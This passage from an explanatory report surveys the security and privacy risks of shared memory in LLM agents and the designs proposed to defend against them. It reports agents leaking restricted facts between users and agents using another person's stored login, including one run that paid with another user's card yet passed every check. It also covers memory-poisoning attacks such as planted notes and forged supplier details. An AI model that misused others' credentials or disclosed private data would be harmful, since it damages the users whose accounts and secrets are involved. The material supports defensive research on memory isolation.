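These rates show that an agent often fails to recognise the limits of a convention when a related task comes up. They don't estimate how often ordinary colleagues mislead one another, because the researchers chose later tasks that were related to each convention. The errors can also be hard to notice. On one hospital database, nearly all the failures were confident wrong answers with no error message.

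The researchers then had a model remove personal conventions from each record before saving it. On Slack, contamination fell from 57% to 6%. On the hospital databases, it fell only from 60% to 41% and from 71% to 33%, because the cleaned records still contained code that applied the old convention. A rounding rule may be a single function a program could find and remove, but a procedure can shape the whole solution. Self-written skills could have the same problem, since a skill may build a convention into its steps without stating it.

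### Private facts and other people's accounts

Shared memory can also expose information that one user never meant to give another. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a hypothetical research group whose agent saves one scientist's preferred experimental settings in a shared playbook. When a colleague asks what the group is working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the scientist's unpublished research. No single setting looks confidential, so a filter for secrets might remove nothing.

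*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested agents for accidental leaks in 265 workplace scenarios. Each fact had a list of the users allowed to know it. For instance, a scheduler might need to know that a colleague is busy at ten, but not that the colleague has a medical appointment. With GPT-5.6 Sol and no memory, agents exposed 14.9% to 28.0% of the restricted facts to someone not allowed to know them, depending on how strongly the prompt stressed privacy. When each agent had both a private store and access to a common one, they exposed 35.6% to 50.0%. The share of needed facts that the agents gathered also rose, by 14 to 25 percentage points.

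The agents decided what to put in the common store, and they often judged badly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that developers train most language models for conversations with one user, so the models don't learn to keep track of who is allowed to know what. It cites leakage of roughly 40% when models summarised meetings with several participants, despite explicit privacy instructions.

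A leaked credential can lead to action in someone else's account. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, pooled 763 past logins from 99 simulated users of everyday apps. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the five notes returned by the search included another user's login. Yet agents rarely used one. In the main tests of ordinary retrieval, DeepSeek's model did so in none of 60 runs with one wording of the notes and in 3 of 60 with another. The researchers therefore separate the probability of harm into three parts:

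Pr(harm) = Pr(exposure) × Pr(use, given exposure) × Pr(account changed, given use).

The second part rose sharply when the memory lacked the user's own login and presented another person's as the user's. In that deliberately difficult test, Claude Sonnet 5 used the wrong login in 31 of 35 runs and changed the other person's account in 15 of those 31, so about 43% of all runs caused harm. The seven models tested used the wrong login in 80% to 94% of runs.

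Some of these runs counted as successes under the benchmark's scoring. In one, the agent bought the right earbuds with another user's saved card and passed all nine checks. A company that only tests whether its assistant completes the task could easily miss this kind of mistake.

Naming the owner at the start of each login note, or within its wording, reduced misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. Putting the owner's name in a tag at the end was much less reliable, and Sonnet still used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs. Notes that named the wrong owner brought back much of the misuse, so the runtime should take the owner from the authenticated login.

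An owner's name in the text is only a label, though, and doesn't restrict access. Of the retrieval set-ups that So and colleagues examined, only separate stores for each user removed the exposure completely. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, another research team blocked such leaks in three ways: keeping separate stores, filtering the search by owner, and checking each result's owner before the model received it.

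Programmers sometimes miss a code path when they restrict access to memories. MemClaw kept different customers' notes apart, but an agent that requested a note by its identifier could initially bypass the limits within its own organisation. The company fixed this during the study by Margalit and colleagues. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes another memory system that extracted facts from one user's private notes and saved them without an owner, which made them visible throughout the system. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside users and fixed it with one line of code. In the benchmark from *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), the tool AgentMemory failed to keep users' memories apart. According to a later bug report, its shared search omitted the filter for each agent's scope.

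### How far a planted note can spread

A simple calculation shows how sharing changes the scale of an attack. Suppose a company has 1,000 users, and each has a 0.1% chance of saving a planted note during some period. If every user has an isolated store, the expected number of affected users is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

If they all use one store, a single planted note can reach everyone. The chance that at least one user saves such a note is

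1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

In this example, the chance that someone saves a planted note is 63% whether stores are isolated or shared, but sharing raises the average number of exposed users from 1 to 632. The false note can influence an exposed user's agent, but the agent won't always act on it.

The calculation assumes that users' mistakes are independent, that a shared note reaches everyone, and that nobody reviews or removes it. More generally, suppose that *n* users each save a planted note with probability *p*, that review catches a share *c* of those notes before they enter the shared store, and that each remaining note reaches a share *r* of users before someone deletes it. The expected number of exposed users is then

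*n* [1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *c*)*r*)ⁿ].

| Design, for 1,000 users | Chance that a planted note gets in | Average number of exposed users |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated stores | 63% | 1 |
| Shared store, no protection | 63% | 632 |
| Shared store, review catches 90% | 9.5% | 95 |
| Shared store, each note reaches only 5% of users | 63% | 49 |
| Shared store with both protections | 9.5% | 5 |

Review alone would have to catch about 99.9% of planted notes to bring the average down to one, and none of the content filters tested on agent memory comes close. The 5% figure could mean that notes are deleted quickly or seldom recalled. A note about the furniture supplier might affect only the few employees who pay it, while a false rule about all payments would come up much more often.

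The independence assumption favours isolated stores. Suppose a forger sends the same email to all 1,000 users, and their assistants either all save it or all ignore it. If the chance of saving it is still 0.1%, both designs expose one user on average, because there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 are exposed. Real attacks probably fall between these cases, since colleagues often use the same model and receive similar messages. Cleaning up after a mass email could also be harder with isolated stores, because investigators would have to find and delete a copy in each one.

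The probability *p* may also differ between the designs. A shared store is a more valuable target, and any of its users could attack the others, as in the MINJA attack, which requires only queries. But a company can review one shared store more carefully than 1,000 private ones.

### Designs between the extremes

Most proposals keep some notes private and share others. They differ mainly in who or what decides which notes to share, and in where the software enforces that decision.

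Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, divides memory into a private tier and a shared tier. As Johnson and colleagues describe it, the system represents permissions as a graph that links users to the agents they may use. Each piece of memory has a provenance record, and the rules for reading and writing can change over time. Jiang and colleagues note that the design has no formal guarantee against malicious memories.

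The system in *AIM* enforces the private label inside the search index, much as permissions can filter a document search. The filter follows fixed rules, but a language model assigns the labels, and it was right 96.0% of the time on 672 invented interactions. If the model wrongly labels a private note public, the note becomes available to everyone, even if the filter works correctly. The public label also doesn't show that a note is true, so a planted supplier announcement could pass as company news.

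Wang and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes earlier. Their system separates the record of each user's task into reusable and protected material and sends each part to a different note writer. The runtime saves notes from the protected material only in that user's own memory, and the note writer cannot override this. In about 18,000 checks per version, three of the four versions tested never put planted private facts where other users could read them, and the fourth did so four times. Ordinary preferences leaked more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks.

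A company can instead keep everything private until someone chooses to share it. In Lum and Zhang's system, other agents can read a note only if it has a valid "shared" mark, and the runtime treats a note with a missing or damaged mark as private. With every note private, the researchers found no exposures in 450 trials. The rule would also have contained the bug in *Entity-Collision*, where a missing owner made a fact public. But the rule depends on identifying the user correctly. During development, the system sometimes used an agent's identifier in place of the user's, which mixed up users' memories in trials that ran at the same time.

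*Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more deliberate kind of export, in which a user shares a saved workspace containing the task description, tool settings and finished output, but no chat transcripts. Owners have full control, stewards may edit the shared version, and viewers may use it with their own data but can't change the original. The purchasing department could use this to share a checked template for comparing suppliers without the conversations in which buyers discussed their negotiating limits.

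These permissions don't determine which notes are worth sharing. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that organisations need an explicit process for selecting them, because a shared note affects how other agents behave. Its evidence is records from one running system, and it doesn't compare selection methods. The purchasing department could reasonably share facts about the invoice software after a quick review, keep personal preferences private, and leave bank account details in the finance department's supplier register.

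### Shared endorsements in PerMIT

PerMIT, whose gate asks a user to confirm each untrusted value before a tool uses it, also has a shared tier in which users' confirmations count together. Jiang and colleagues designed it so that people would not each have to check the same entry. It works as follows:

1. A user or an automated verifier confirms an exact value for a particular tool. The system signs and logs the decision, which counts as one endorsement of the shared entry.
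2. Each identity can endorse an entry only once. When the entry has *N* recent endorsements for that tool, it becomes "community-confirmed", and later users no longer have to confirm it.
3. If someone rejects the entry, the system flags it and stops its promotion but doesn't delete it. Other users can still use it after confirming it themselves.
4. The next *k* eligible users who need the entry act as a panel. If enough of them reject it, the system removes it from the shared tier. If enough accept it, it can again become community-confirmed.

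The panel prevents one mistaken or hostile user from deleting a good entry. Its members already need to check the value, so nobody has to recruit separate reviewers.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, a growing community reduces the risks of promoting a false entry and of removing a good one, without raising the average number of confirmations per user. A simulation of five billion promotion attempts agreed with the proof. They also had up to 90 autonomous agents build shared knowledge bases for customer-service tasks. None of the attacks they injected directly became community-confirmed, and new agents with access to the shared knowledge did significantly better on telecom tasks they hadn't met before.

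Using several people or models as checkers gives much less protection if they tend to make the same mistakes. If five people each wrongly accept a false account number 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five accept it is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five check it against the same forged email, the chance could be close to 10%. Automated verifiers that use the same language model might also make the same mistake. An attacker can also try to supply the endorsements from fake accounts, so the guarantee depends on limiting how many identities one attacker can control.

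Community confirmation also removes the prompt at which a later user might have noticed the error. That seems worthwhile for a troubleshooting step that many people have tried, because a wrong step would probably have failed for some of them. But a payment to a forged account produces no error on the payer's side, so early users would have no reason to reject the account details. The company would still need to check bank details against evidence from outside the pool, such as a call to the supplier.

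### Comparing local and global memory on the same tasks

The experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They tested local, global and mixed memory on the same tasks and measured success, preferences and privacy. Mixed memory was the most successful and kept far more preferences than global memory, which is evidence against treating local and global memory as an either-or choice. They did not test deliberate poisoning, but they say a deployed system would need defences against people who contribute misleading lessons on purpose.

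Gupta and colleagues also compared memory set-ups on the same scenarios, again without attackers. They ran each scenario separately, so a false note could not affect later tasks. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark with 91 long episodes involving several people, found that shared-memory agents struggled to be useful, respect access limits and honour deletion requests all at once. Jiang and colleagues tested attacks, but they compared new agents with shared knowledge to new agents without it, not to agents that had built up their own local memory.

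So none of these experiments compares local and global memory for both usefulness and resistance to poisoning. Researchers could do this by planting the same false notes in isolated, fully shared and mixed stores while many users carried out the same work. They would need to measure how many tasks were completed, how many users had agents that acted on a false note, and how long a correction took to reach everyone affected. Correction time matters because one of the main practical arguments for sharing is that a fix can reach everyone quickly.
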